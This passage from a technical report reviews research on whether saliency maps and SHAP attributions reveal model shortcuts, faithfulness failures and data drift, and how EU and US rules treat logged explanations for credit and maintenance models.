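| Knees | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Knees | SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Knees | Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
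| Knees | Guided Backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Dogs | Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Dogs | Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

The known-signal scores, from 0.47 to 0.88, largely overlap with the false-alarm scores, from 0.41 to 0.81. The faulty model's score is at most 0.21 above the sound model's, and for plain gradients on the dog photographs it is 0.05 below. An auditor usually has no sound version of the model for comparison, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the model relies on the tag. Guided Backpropagation, which failed the 2018 checks, has the highest known-signal scores here and nearly always the highest false-alarm scores.

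Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the last column that the maps don't reveal a tag the auditor doesn't know about. The numbers support this well for Guided Backpropagation. They are harder to interpret for the other three methods, which scored 0.32 to 0.42, a weak similarity on the researchers' own scale. The faulty and sound models therefore produced rather different maps, but two sound models might differ just as much from each other, and the table doesn't include that comparison.

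Blur was much harder to find than the tag. The known-signal scores fell to between 0.13 and 0.35, so the maps did poorly even for someone who knows to look for blur. A table in the appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on the hand X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the blur result is less certain than the tag result.

To confirm with these maps that a model relies on a tag, an auditor needs an image that contains the tag and must compute the map for the class the tag predicts. Both steps require already suspecting the tag. Someone looking through stored heatmaps from a clinic that doesn't use tags will see only hands. An auditor who does suspect the tag can instead test the model directly by pasting the tag onto other images, as the researchers did. The same method works for blur.

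The experiment used only images and did not include SHAP. Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings extend to time series, which make up much of the input to a maintenance engineer's models. People in the paper's user study also had trouble spotting the faults.

### Traces of a fault that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reported a more favourable result in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They put a second network in the auditor's place to test whether heatmaps contain any information about an unknown fault, including information that people can't see.

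For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole picture), the researchers trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models to classify simple shapes. They then trained a separate network to tell faulty models from sound ones, using Integrated Gradients maps from 70 models of each kind, and tested it on maps from the remaining 60 models. The network's accuracy on this test is the Explainer Divergence Score, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

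The scores were 0.72 to 0.83 on flat shapes and 0.99 to 1.00 on rendered three-dimensional ones. When images of the three-dimensional shapes neither contained the signal nor belonged to the class the signal predicted, the second network still identified faulty models at least 98% of the time, although Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those maps that would alert a person. Its accuracy on such images of flat shapes was only 0.59 to 0.69.

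This is good evidence that a planted fault changes the maps, at least for toy images, and it fits the low similarity between faulty and sound models in the X-ray experiment. For an audit trail, this means the record looks different when the model is at fault, but a reader may be unable to use the difference.

The second network in this experiment learned from 70 models with exactly the fault in question. To copy the method, an auditor would have to know which fault to suspect and plant it in dozens of models, so the experiment doesn't show that auditors could use a second network instead.

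Cardozo and colleagues also found a weakness in the similarity scores. In a test with artificial heatmaps, a perfect map scored 1.000 on the known-signal measure and a map of random noise scored 0.965. The divergence score for the same noise was 0.51, a correct indication that the map was worthless. Adebayo and colleagues had reported that two images of random noise score almost zero on structural similarity, so these scores seem to depend heavily on details such as how the maps are scaled. The gaps between faulty and sound models in the X-ray table are therefore safer to interpret than the scores themselves.

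A large collection of maps may be more useful than any single one for finding faults that nobody suspects. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines saliency maps with maps that divide each image into segments, to summarise which kinds of segment influence a model across a dataset. The method can pick out watermarks in photographs of horses, and it found planted shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of images and in varying places. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups maps by recurring spatial patterns, because a single summary can hide a shortcut that affects only some images. An organisation that stores a map with every recommendation already has the saliency maps for this kind of analysis.

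Someone still has to recognise the pattern as a fault. Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, point out that most checks with heatmaps assume a visible cue. Models can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray or a brain scan using cues that people don't see. They rank image regions by average attribution and compare the rankings of three models: the one under test, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict sex itself. The auditor doesn't need to see the cue to make this comparison, but has to specify the attribute to test for.

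### Maps and lesions

Localisation tests on medical images can use a radiologist's outline of a tumour instead of a planted fault. They measure how much of a saliency map falls inside the outline, but they can't separate errors in the map from errors in the model. If the map highlights a corner of the image away from the tumour, it may misrepresent what the model used, or it may correctly show that the model relied on a tag in that corner.

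A close match between a heatmap and a lesion is also ambiguous. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) warn in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that the two may overlap because of the image's structure or how it was prepared, whether or not the model used the lesion. A method that favours bright, compact objects would do well on many tumours.

Their own study used a transformer network that sorts breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and lesion-free. In the malignant scan they show, every map made for the malignant class highlighted the lesion. But when they removed the highlighted regions from the test scans, the effect on the model differed substantially between mapping methods. The network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly and found 53% of the malignant ones. With a model that errs this often, a map that misses the lesion could easily be an accurate record of a bad decision.

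Poolpol and colleagues also cite work by Wollek and colleagues in which radiologists found attention-based maps useful. But the radiologists' approval shows only that the maps are plausible. Comparing a map with a radiologist's outline of the lesion shows little more, unless independent evidence shows that the model uses the lesion.

### Removing what the map highlights

Removal tests are meant to check whether a saliency map is faithful without planting a fault in the model. In a deletion test, software covers patches of the image in order, from most to least highlighted, and records the model's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the confidence curve. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the most highlighted patches first, so a larger area is better.

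The result depends on how the patches are removed. In the breast MRI study, Poolpol and colleagues compared the maps with a random ordering of patches, using a score where lower is better. When they covered patches in black, the maps barely differed from random, scoring between 0.346 and 0.358 against 0.355. One method, HiResCAM, did slightly worse than random. When they instead excluded the patches from the transformer's attention computation, the random ordering scored 0.512 and the two best methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, both scored 0.336. The color of the covering also affected which method did best. Gradient Attention Rollout came first with black patches and Grad-CAM with white ones.

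Covering patches of an MRI scan with black squares fails as a test because the network wasn't trained on scans that look like that. Its confidence may collapse because the image is strange, whichever patches are missing. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that the replacements that remove the most information also push images away from the training data fastest. Insertion has a similar problem, since it starts from a strange image and gives higher scores to maps that make the image look normal in the fewest steps.

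One way around this is to remove the highlighted parts from the training images and train the model again. Poolpol and colleagues recount that when Hooker and colleagues did this in an earlier benchmark, several attribution methods performed close to a random ordering. But retraining produces a different model from the one an auditor wants to know about.

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, shows that retraining, insertion, deletion and a further variant rank the same methods differently. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map that outscored leading methods on existing measures. Researchers still use insertion and deletion curves. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (October 2026) scores maps by subtracting the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve. It runs the test with two kinds of replacement for the removed input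 because that choice is known to affect the result. A supplier's faithfulness score is easier to judge alongside the score of a random map and an account of how the test removed parts of the input.

### Benchmarks with built-in answers

Recent benchmarks train the model on incomplete images, so that removing part of an image during testing does not produce a kind the model has never seen. FunnyBirds, an earlier dataset, consists of artificial birds assembled from parts such as beaks, wings and tails, and its training images include birds with parts missing. A wing's importance is the change in the network's output when the wing is removed. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended this approach to black-and-white silhouettes, tables and time series. They made the time series by tracing each bird's outline and recording its distance from the centre. The time series are especially useful because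 there have been few good signal datasets with known correct explanations. The researchers report significant limitations across nine methods, including KernelSHAP.

Their answer key reflects one choice of what to measure, though, which is the effect of removing one part and leaving everything else in place. In the pump model from earlier, that gives the flag 0.60 and vibration 0.40, while the exact SHAP values are 0.50 and 0.30. For tables, the key is the change in output when one input drops by a hundredth of its range. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP values can't be relied on to show the effects of small changes like this. A low score for SHAP on such a table would be a good reason not to read the values as sensitivities, but it would not show that the software computed them wrongly.

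Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) wrote some of the models in *XAI-Units* by hand, so that every weight is known. Each model isolates one kind of behaviour, like a unit test in software engineering. In one, a yes/no input cancels the effect of another input, as a fever drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring. In another, an input of zero matters a great deal, as a heart rate of zero would, but methods that use zero as their baseline tend to give it no credit.

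A third model includes irrelevant inputs as a test. These inputs add the same amount to the score of every class, and the amounts cancel when the model turns its scores into probabilities. They should therefore get an attribution of zero when the software explains the probabilities, but they correctly receive credit when it explains the raw score of one class, because they contribute to that score. An engineer who doesn't record which output was explained can't tell whether a nonzero attribution is an error.

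Using these tests, Lee and colleagues also found that a popular attribution library did not work as it should. An engineering team can use small hand-built models to check its own installation with little effort before relying on it.

### SHAP on the inside of a language model

Xie and Al-Moubayed tested SHAP against measured effects inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP* (October 2026). They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts the model's internal activity into a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. SHAP divided the probe's output among the features.

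To measure what the features do, the researchers slightly raised each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and recorded how far this shifted the model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. They then compared the ranking of these effects with the ranking by SHAP. For the size of the effect, the correlation was 0.26 with a linear probe and 0.28 with a small neural network as the probe. For its direction, towards "wonderful" or "awful", the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, and neither differed reliably from zero. The result for size was also fragile, since no correlation remained significant after correction for the number of tests when the researchers drew random samples of 20 features instead of using all 116.

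SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed with each other (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) far better than with the measured effects when the probe was a neural network. Similar rankings from three attribution methods are therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

The lack of agreement on direction does not show that SHAP is unreliable in general, partly because SHAP explained the probe, while the measured effects came from GPT-2. The probe can use a feature that correlates with positive sentences but has no effect on the next word GPT-2 predicts.

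The other is averaging. As in any linear model, the linear probe's SHAP values depend on each feature's distance from its baseline average, and Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged them over 2,000 sentences. The distances nearly cancel over that many similar sentences, and the sign of what remains may depend on which sentences happened to be in each sample. The probe's weights, which don't have this problem, did correlate with the measured directions (0.41).

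An audit trail would store SHAP values for individual cases, where the results were a little better. Among the features active in a given sentence, single-sentence SHAP values correlated with the direction of the effect at an average of 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network. The averaged values did much worse on the same features, at −0.31 and −0.44. The single-sentence correlations are still too weak for anyone to rely on the sign of a particular feature's SHAP value.

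Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP separated the features that had changed from randomly chosen ones fairly well, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, SHAP scored 0.52, although GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of those pairs. They suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, so none stands out.

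## Models that lean on outdated inputs

A deployed model can also go wrong by relying on inputs that were once sensible, unlike a hospital tag or a watermark, which never had anything to do with the task. The pump model's service flag could mislead an engineer in several ways. A mechanic may have serviced the pump without clearing the flag, leaving a stale value. The flag may be correct but no longer predict failure, because the plant now services its pumps differently. Researchers call this change in the link between input and outcome concept shift or concept drift. Or overdue pumps may fail slightly more often, while the model raises their predicted risk by much more. In that case nothing is out of date, and the model has given the flag too much weight since training.

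Each problem needs a different repair. If the flag is stale, someone has to correct the database, and the model then returns 0.30 for this pump instead of 0.90. Retraining would not help, just as it would not repair a defective sensor, an example from *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024). If the link is broken, the usual repair is to retrain the model on recent data or remove the flag. If the flag has too much weight, someone first has to work out how much it should have.

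The stored record looks the same in all of these cases, with an attribution of 0.50 for the flag. An engineer who suspects a stale value will learn more from the date the flag was set, if the system stores it.

### When the flag stops predicting failure

Suppose the pump model was accurate when it went into service, so that 90% of flagged, vibrating pumps did fail. The plant then changes its servicing, and vibrating pumps now fail 30% of the time and quiet ones 10%, with or without the flag. The model hasn't changed, so it still returns 0.90 for a flagged, vibrating pump. With the same baseline, the SHAP values are still 0.50 for the flag and 0.30 for vibration. These values describe the model correctly, and a reviewer who compares this year's records with last year's will find nothing wrong.

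The fault becomes visible if the Shapley rule divides the model's error instead of its output. A common measure of error for probabilities is the log loss. For an output p, it is −ln(1 − p) if the pump keeps running and −ln(p) if it fails, so a confident wrong prediction costs the most. For a pump that did not fail, the model's four possible outputs of 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.90 have losses of 0.11, 0.36, 0.69 and 2.30. With the unflagged, quiet pump as the baseline, the calculation is:

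| Order of joining | Vibration adds to the loss | Flag adds to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration, then flag | 0.25 | 1.95 |
| Flag, then vibration | 1.61 | 0.59 |
| Average | 0.93 | 1.27 |

The flag gets +1.27 and vibration +0.93, so the flag contributed most to the error in this prediction. Nobody can calculate these numbers until they know whether the pump failed, which may take months. If the plant replaces every pump that the model rates as risky, it may never learn whether those pumps would have failed.

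One pump is also weak evidence. When the model was still accurate, one in ten flagged, vibrating pumps kept running, and each of them would have produced the same +1.27. The average over many pumps is more informative. A negative average means that an input reduces the error, and a positive one means that it adds to it:

| Pumps | Flag, before the change | Flag, after | Vibration, before the change | Vibration, after |
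|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and vibrating | −1.09 | +0.48 | −0.67 | +0.40 |
| Flagged and quiet | −0.51 | +0.37 | 0 | 0 |
| Unflagged and vibrating | 0 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

The flag used to improve the model's predictions, but it now worsens them for every pump that has it. Vibration predicts failure as well as it ever did, but it also looks harmful on flagged pumps because the Shapley rule splits the harm from its interaction with the flag between the two inputs. An engineer who looked only at flagged, vibrating pumps might replace good vibration sensors, even though the unflagged pumps show that vibration still helps.

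### Monitoring the loss in a hospital

Lundberg and colleagues tested this kind of monitoring on hospital records in the same paper that described TreeSHAP. Their model predicted how long a patient would spend in the operating room, using 2,185 inputs that included diagnosis codes, procedure types, the room and words from free-text notes. The data covered 147,000 procedures at two large hospitals from 2012 to 2016. The researchers trained the model on the first year and ran it on the next three as a simulated deployment. They then divided the squared error of each prediction among the inputs and plotted each input's share over time.

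TreeSHAP's default version can't divide a model's error exactly among its inputs, because the error is not a simple sum over the trees. So Lundberg and colleagues used the alternative version, with 200 background cases.

The researchers introduced one fault themselves by swapping the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 two-thirds of the way through the data, a mistake a programmer could easily make while changing the software that feeds the model. The model's overall error did not noticeably change, because few procedures took place in those rooms. In the plot for room 6, however, the input's contribution to the error went from negative to positive at the swap. A monitor that counted how often each room appears would also have missed the fault if the two rooms were equally busy.

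The plot for general anaesthesia had an unexpected spike soon after the simulated deployment began. Lundberg and colleagues traced it to procedures at one hospital where the field for the type of anaesthesia was blank. The software normally filled in this field when staff completed a note about putting the patient to sleep, but a temporary configuration fault had broken the connection. Nobody had noticed the problem while cleaning the data.

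They also found an input that had become less useful over time. It recorded whether the patient was having an ablation for atrial fibrillation, a procedure that treats an irregular heartbeat by scarring heart tissue. The input reduced the model's error during training and early in the deployment, then helped less and less, and eventually increased the error. The procedure had become shorter because the hospital had started using a catheter that freezes the tissue, which is faster than burning it point by point. Better burning catheters and specialised technicians had also saved time. The input was still correct for each patient, but the model still predicted that these patients would stay in the room as long as they used to. The change in the input's effect on the error between the first 30,000 and the last 60,000 procedures of the deployment was far too large to be chance (p = 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹).

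This is the strongest evidence that attributions can help find outdated inputs. It includes a real data fault and a real change in medical practice. In both cases the plot showed the researchers which input to investigate, but they had to go back to the hospital to learn the cause.

The setting was also favourable, because the hospital knows the true duration of a procedure as soon as the patient leaves the room, whereas a maintenance team may wait months for a failure. The researchers also knew which room to check for the planted fault. Some of the 2,185 plots, one for each input, will rise or spike by chance, and the study does not measure how many false alarms an operator would have to investigate. Because the researchers worked with old records, the study does not show that hospital staff would have caught the problems at the time.

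### Stable rankings and falling performance

Many organisations don't learn outcomes soon enough to calculate a model's error, so they monitor the attributions for its outputs instead. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, tested whether TreeSHAP rankings change when a model's performance falls. They trained random forests and boosted trees, two common ways of combining decision trees, on five datasets: household spending, reoffending, credit risk, crime in US communities, and artificial data.

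Most of the drift was noise that the researchers added to the test data. In one version, they added random numbers from a normal distribution. In the other, which they called uniform noise, they multiplied inputs by random factors between 1.5 and 3.5 and shifted them up or down. In the only test with natural drift, they trained models on spending data from 2017 to 2019 and tested them on data from 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic.

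The researchers ranked the inputs by their average absolute TreeSHAP value before and after the drift. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. These are some of their results:

| Data and drift | Model | AUC before | AUC after | Top five inputs after the drift |
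|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, normal noise | Random forest | 94.7% | 84.6% | Same inputs, same order |
| Spending, uniform noise | Boosted trees | 85.4% | 79.5% | Same inputs, same order |
| Spending, normal noise | Random forest | 87.0% | 87.0% | Same inputs, same order |
| Spending, 2020 | Random forest | 85.9% | 84.5% | Same inputs, same order |
| Spending, 2020 | Boosted trees | 85.6% | 82.9% | Four of the five, two in their old places |
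| Crime, uniform noise | Boosted trees | 89.4% | 81.4% | Four of the five, one in its old place |

The top two rows support the paper's main claim. The artificial-data model lost ten points of AUC, but an auditor comparing its five leading inputs would have seen no change. In the crime data, however, only one of the top three inputs stayed in the top three. In the natural test, the boosted trees lost more performance than the random forest, and their ranking changed more. The model in the third row had not lost performance, so its stable ranking is not a failure of TreeSHAP.

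Zafar and colleagues attribute the stability to the way local methods alter the data around each case and fit a simple model to the result. That describes some other attribution methods better than TreeSHAP, which calculates its values from the model's trees. A simpler explanation is that the model stayed the same, and adding noise to many inputs at once need not change which ones affect the output most.

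The researchers altered the inputs but kept the old outcomes, so their noise also weakened the link between inputs and outcomes, although they describe it as a change in the inputs alone. The noise resembles failing sensors more than a change in how people spend money or how pumps wear out. The results therefore show that a stable ranking can hide a serious loss of performance, but not how often this happens in practice.

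Adding strong noise to age and race in the reoffending data raised the random forest's false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend but whom it predicted would, from 38% to 70% in the protected group and from 10% to 36% in the privileged group. Accuracy fell by only about four percentage points in each group. Age was not among TreeSHAP's top five inputs before or after the noise, so comparing those lists would not have raised any suspicion. Identifying false positives requires knowing whether people reoffended, and attributions of the model's output don't contain that information.

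As an alternative, Zafar and colleagues trained a small decision tree to imitate the model, once on the original data and once on the drifted data, and compared the two trees. This comparison was more sensitive than TreeSHAP, but it also reacted to harmless changes. On the spending data with normal noise, only two of the random forest's top five inputs stayed in the tree's top five, although the AUC had barely moved. The full framework combines TreeSHAP, the small tree, a test for changes in the inputs and an estimate of performance based on the model's confidence. It raised an alert in every experiment. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test it on data without drift, so it is unclear how often it would raise a false alert.

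### Explanation shift

A ranking leaves out most of what SHAP values contain. The flag's average attribution could fall by a third without the flag losing first place. Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation Shift*, proposed comparing the full distributions of SHAP values on old and new data. A later version of the method trains a second model, the detector, to tell the two apart. The steps are:

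1. Compute SHAP values for a set of cases like those in the training data.
2. Compute SHAP values for the new cases, using the same model.
3. Train the detector to guess from a case's SHAP values whether the case is old or new.
4. Test the detector on cases it has not seen. An AUC near 50% means that it can't tell them apart, and a higher AUC means that the SHAP values have shifted.

If the detector is a simple linear model, its coefficients also show which inputs' attributions have changed. None of this requires outcomes.

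Unlike watching the inputs directly, the method doesn't raise false alarms over changes in inputs that the model doesn't use. It can also find changes that cancel out in the model's output. Suppose a model adds two sensor readings, one usually between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2, and a technician swaps the cables. The outputs look the same as before, but both sensors' SHAP values shift. If two cases with the same baseline do have different outputs, completeness guarantees that at least one SHAP value differs too.

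In one experiment, the outcome was roughly the product of two inputs. The correlation between the inputs rose from 0 to 0.2, while each input's distribution stayed the same. Separate tests on the two inputs detected no change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but tests on their SHAP values did (p below 10⁻¹⁴⁷). But a check on the model's outputs would also have detected the change, because when a model multiplies two independent inputs that average zero, each input's SHAP value is half the output.

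Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, compared explanation shift with seven other measures in a similar experiment, increasing the correlation between two inputs step by step and checking how closely each measure tracked the change. Explanation shift had a correlation of 0.99 with the size of the change, compared with 0.97 and 0.96 for two measures based only on the model's outputs and 0.18 for a detector trained on the raw inputs. The low score may be due to the detector rather than the raw inputs, since a linear model can't detect a changed correlation between inputs whose averages stay the same.

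In another test, on census data, he added growing numbers of people from a group missing from the training data. Explanation shift correlated with the group's size at 0.98, but a standard statistical test on the inputs did just as well, at 0.99. The better argument for the method is that the detector's coefficients help explain the shift. For a model trained on Californian data from 2014, the largest shift was in Puerto Rico in 2018, and the coefficients identified place of birth as the main reason.

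These experiments measure how well each method tracks changes in the data, not falls in accuracy. The 2022 paper presented explanation shift as a better indicator of declining performance. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) were more cautious in a longer paper, also called *Explanation Shift*. They cite proofs that nobody can predict a model's decline from unlabelled data without further assumptions, and say that their method gives engineers hints but does not overcome this limit.

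SHAP values cannot reveal a broken link between an input and the outcome, because they depend only on the model, the inputs and the baseline, and a broken link changes none of these. For example, if service flags on pumps stay as common as before but no longer predict failure, the SHAP values stay exactly the same, and no detector can find a difference in them. The distribution of the flag's SHAP values would shift if mechanics stopped clearing the flags, because more pumps would then carry one. Mougan Navarro explicitly states the negative result for broken links.

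An experiment in the 2022 paper seems to contradict it, because SHAP values revealed a changed link between inputs and outcome. But the researchers found the change by comparing the SHAP values of two models, one trained on the old outcomes and the other on the new ones. An organisation needs the new outcomes to make this comparison, and if it has them, it can also simply check whether its old model still predicts them.

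Two engineers monitoring the same model could disagree about whether its explanations have shifted if they use different versions of SHAP. In one of Mougan Navarro's mathematical examples, a linear model's conditional SHAP values shift when its inputs become correlated and the values are recomputed on the new data. The interventional values would keep the same distribution, because in a linear model an input's interventional SHAP value doesn't depend on the other inputs.

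### Monitoring in commercial tools

Amazon and Google both offer attribution monitoring in their machine-learning services. Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, describe how Amazon's works. It ranks the inputs by their SHAP values on the training data, ranks them again on live data, and compares the two rankings:

NDCG = [ Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) ] / [ Σ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) ]

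Here fᵢ is the input ranked i-th on the training data, f′ᵢ is the one ranked i-th on the live data, and a is an input's attribution on the training data. A score of 1 means the ranking is unchanged, and the service raises an alert if the score falls below 0.9.

Suppose the flag's attribution in the pump model was 0.50 in training and vibration's was 0.30. If vibration overtakes the flag in live data, the score is (0.30 + 0.50/1.585) / (0.50 + 0.30/1.585) = 0.89, just low enough to trigger an alert. If the training values had been 0.45 and 0.35, the same swap would produce a score of 0.94, which wouldn't trigger one. If the flag's live attribution dropped from 0.50 to 0.31 while vibration's stayed at 0.30, the score would still be 1, because the formula uses the live values only to rank the inputs.

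Nigenda and colleagues say that a change in attributions can be an early sign of falling accuracy, but their main experiments test other parts of the service (when to retrain, the extra load from storing data, and bias alarms). In Mougan Navarro's census test, this kind of ranking score tracked the size of the new group poorly for a logistic regression (0.37, with wide uncertainty) and better for boosted trees (0.81).

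Decker and colleagues, some of whom work at Siemens, question when monitoring attributions can reliably reveal a real loss of performance, because an important input may drift without doing harm and attributions may be unreliable on unfamiliar data. To test a related idea, they added eight artificial faults, such as fog and specks on the lens, to four sets of small images, including chest X-rays. They could then compare each image before and after, and check whether the pixels whose SHAP values changed most were also the ones whose corruption did the most damage.

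For the other methods, the correlation with the true damage was between −0.01 and 0.32, and never above 0.12 outside the set of handwritten digits. For Explanatory Performance Estimation (XPE), the method the paper introduces, it was between 0.25 and 0.82. XPE matches each new image with the old image it most likely corresponds to, uses the old image's label, and applies the Shapley rule to divide the estimated increase in error among the changed pixels.

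The researchers also trained a network to recognise spoken digits using only men's voices, then tested it on recordings with a growing share of women's voices. As that share rose, XPE and a variant of it gave more weight to the frequencies that distinguish men's and women's voices, but changes in ordinary SHAP values did not follow this pattern. The result is relevant to maintenance because engineers often convert vibration signals into similar maps of frequency over time.

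XPE is useful when a camera gets dirty or a sensor degrades, because the correct label doesn't change. It can't detect a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, because it assumes that similar inputs still have the same outcomes. *DriftGuard* (2026) reports more favorable results for ordinary SHAP values, finding that changes in them can identify the causes of drift in supply-chain forecasts and guide repairs better than forecast errors alone.

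In two of Amazon's own examples, checks simpler than attributions detected the problem. In the first, a lender made it optional for applicants to state their age, which the model had always received in training, and a basic check on the input data raised an alert. In the second, mortgage rates fell, so applicants could afford larger loans on the same income, and a model trained when rates were higher rejected too many of them. The service detected this by comparing predictions with actual outcomes, without any attributions.

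### Too much weight on the latest payment

A model can give an input too much weight without anyone noticing, even when outcomes are available. Suppose a bank's credit model puts the risk of default at 0.55 for every customer whose latest payment is late and 0.15 for everyone else, regardless of their earlier payments. If the baseline is an on-time customer, a late customer's latest payment status gets an attribution of +0.40 and their ten years of earlier payments get zero.

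That attribution gives a credit analyst good reason to ask whether one late payment should count for so much when the customer's record is otherwise spotless. But it can't show whether the model is wrong to rely on the payment, because a recent late payment may really be the best available predictor of default.

The analyst needs to know how often similar customers defaulted. Suppose a quarter of late customers have clean records and 25% of them default, while 65% of the other late customers do. Together they default 55% of the time, so the model is accurate for late customers as a whole. Monitoring the loss also reveals no problem, because the repayment status lowers log loss for late customers by 0.43 on average. It raises the loss by 0.15 for those with clean records, but this is visible only if someone measures their loss separately.

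From those figures, the analyst can conclude that the model overestimates risk for customers with clean records and ask for a model that uses payment history. The decision about one customer may still depend on something outside the data. If the payment was late because the bank's website was down, the recorded status is correct and the attribution describes the model accurately, but the analyst should disregard both.

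## Whether a stored attribution can be reproduced and checked

A bank that refuses a loan over one late payment may have to tell the customer why, and an auditor may later want proof that the late payment was the real reason. European and American rules cover parts of this, but none accepts SHAP values alone as sufficient.

### What the rules require

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or serve as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but days before, an amending law called the AI Omnibus postponed them. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain other EU safety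 laws.

| Article | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12, logging | The system records events automatically throughout its lifetime | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 13, information for deployers | Instructions that help the organisation using the system to interpret its output | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 14, human oversight | The people in charge can interpret the output correctly and override it | December 2027 or August 2028 |
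| 86, right to explanation | People affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation | Probably since August 2026 |

Article 12 does not mention attributions. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification: the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the logs must help identify risks and monitor the system. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual contents (inputs, outputs, time stamps, model versions and errors) are not enough, because many failures come from unclear roles and weak oversight among the people using the system. Articles 19 and 26 require logs to be kept for at least six months, so the log may already be deleted if a pump fails a year after the model classified it as safe.

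Article 86, as given in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of a decision that significantly affects them. Its original date was 2 August 2026. The Omnibus does not mention it, and according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, obligations the amendments don't address keep their old dates. The right may still be hard to use for now, because it depends on a system being high-risk and the article that defines high-risk systems is among those postponed. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure, so a household that loses its water because of a model's advice can't rely on it.

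A model that recommends maintenance is not automatically high-risk. Kowalski (2026) reports in *AI Act* that draft European Commission guidelines treat detecting worn safety-related parts as a safety function, but a system must also meet the other conditions to be high-risk. For machinery, the Omnibus moves the AI requirements into the EU's separate machinery regulation, and the Commission must ensure that the detailed rules apply by 2 August 2028.

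European data-protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about an Austrian credit check, that handing over a complex formula does not satisfy this right. It said that telling people how much different data about them would have changed the result may be enough. SHAP values can't be relied on to show how the output responds to a different input. Running the model again with the changed data, such as a late payment marked as on time, shows this directly.

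In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give applicants the specific main reasons for a refusal or tell them how to get those reasons. The official commentary on Regulation B says that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, but it doesn't prescribe a method for choosing them. As examples for scoring systems, it says a lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. These baselines differ, so one applicant could receive two different sets of reasons, both acceptable. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned in a 2022 circular that post-hoc explanations are approximations and that lenders must be able to validate their accuracy.

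Other financial supervisors have similar reservations. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper that gives its authors' own views, lists inaccuracy, instability and misleading explanations as limits of current techniques. It also describes 2025 guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which comes closest to endorsing SHAP. Under that guidance, an insurer could be allowed to use a complex model on condition that it also uses a tool such as Shapley values and recognises the tool's limits. Where the risk is high or the tool falls short, the insurer could consider a simpler model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would sometimes allow a model that performs better but is hard to explain, with safeguards such as restrictions on where a bank may use it. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, adds that banks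 have no reference truth to check an explanation against.

### Settings that change the numbers

An auditor who recomputes a pump's logged attributions from the same model and inputs can still get different values if the baseline, random seed, output scale, method variant or software version differs from the original run.

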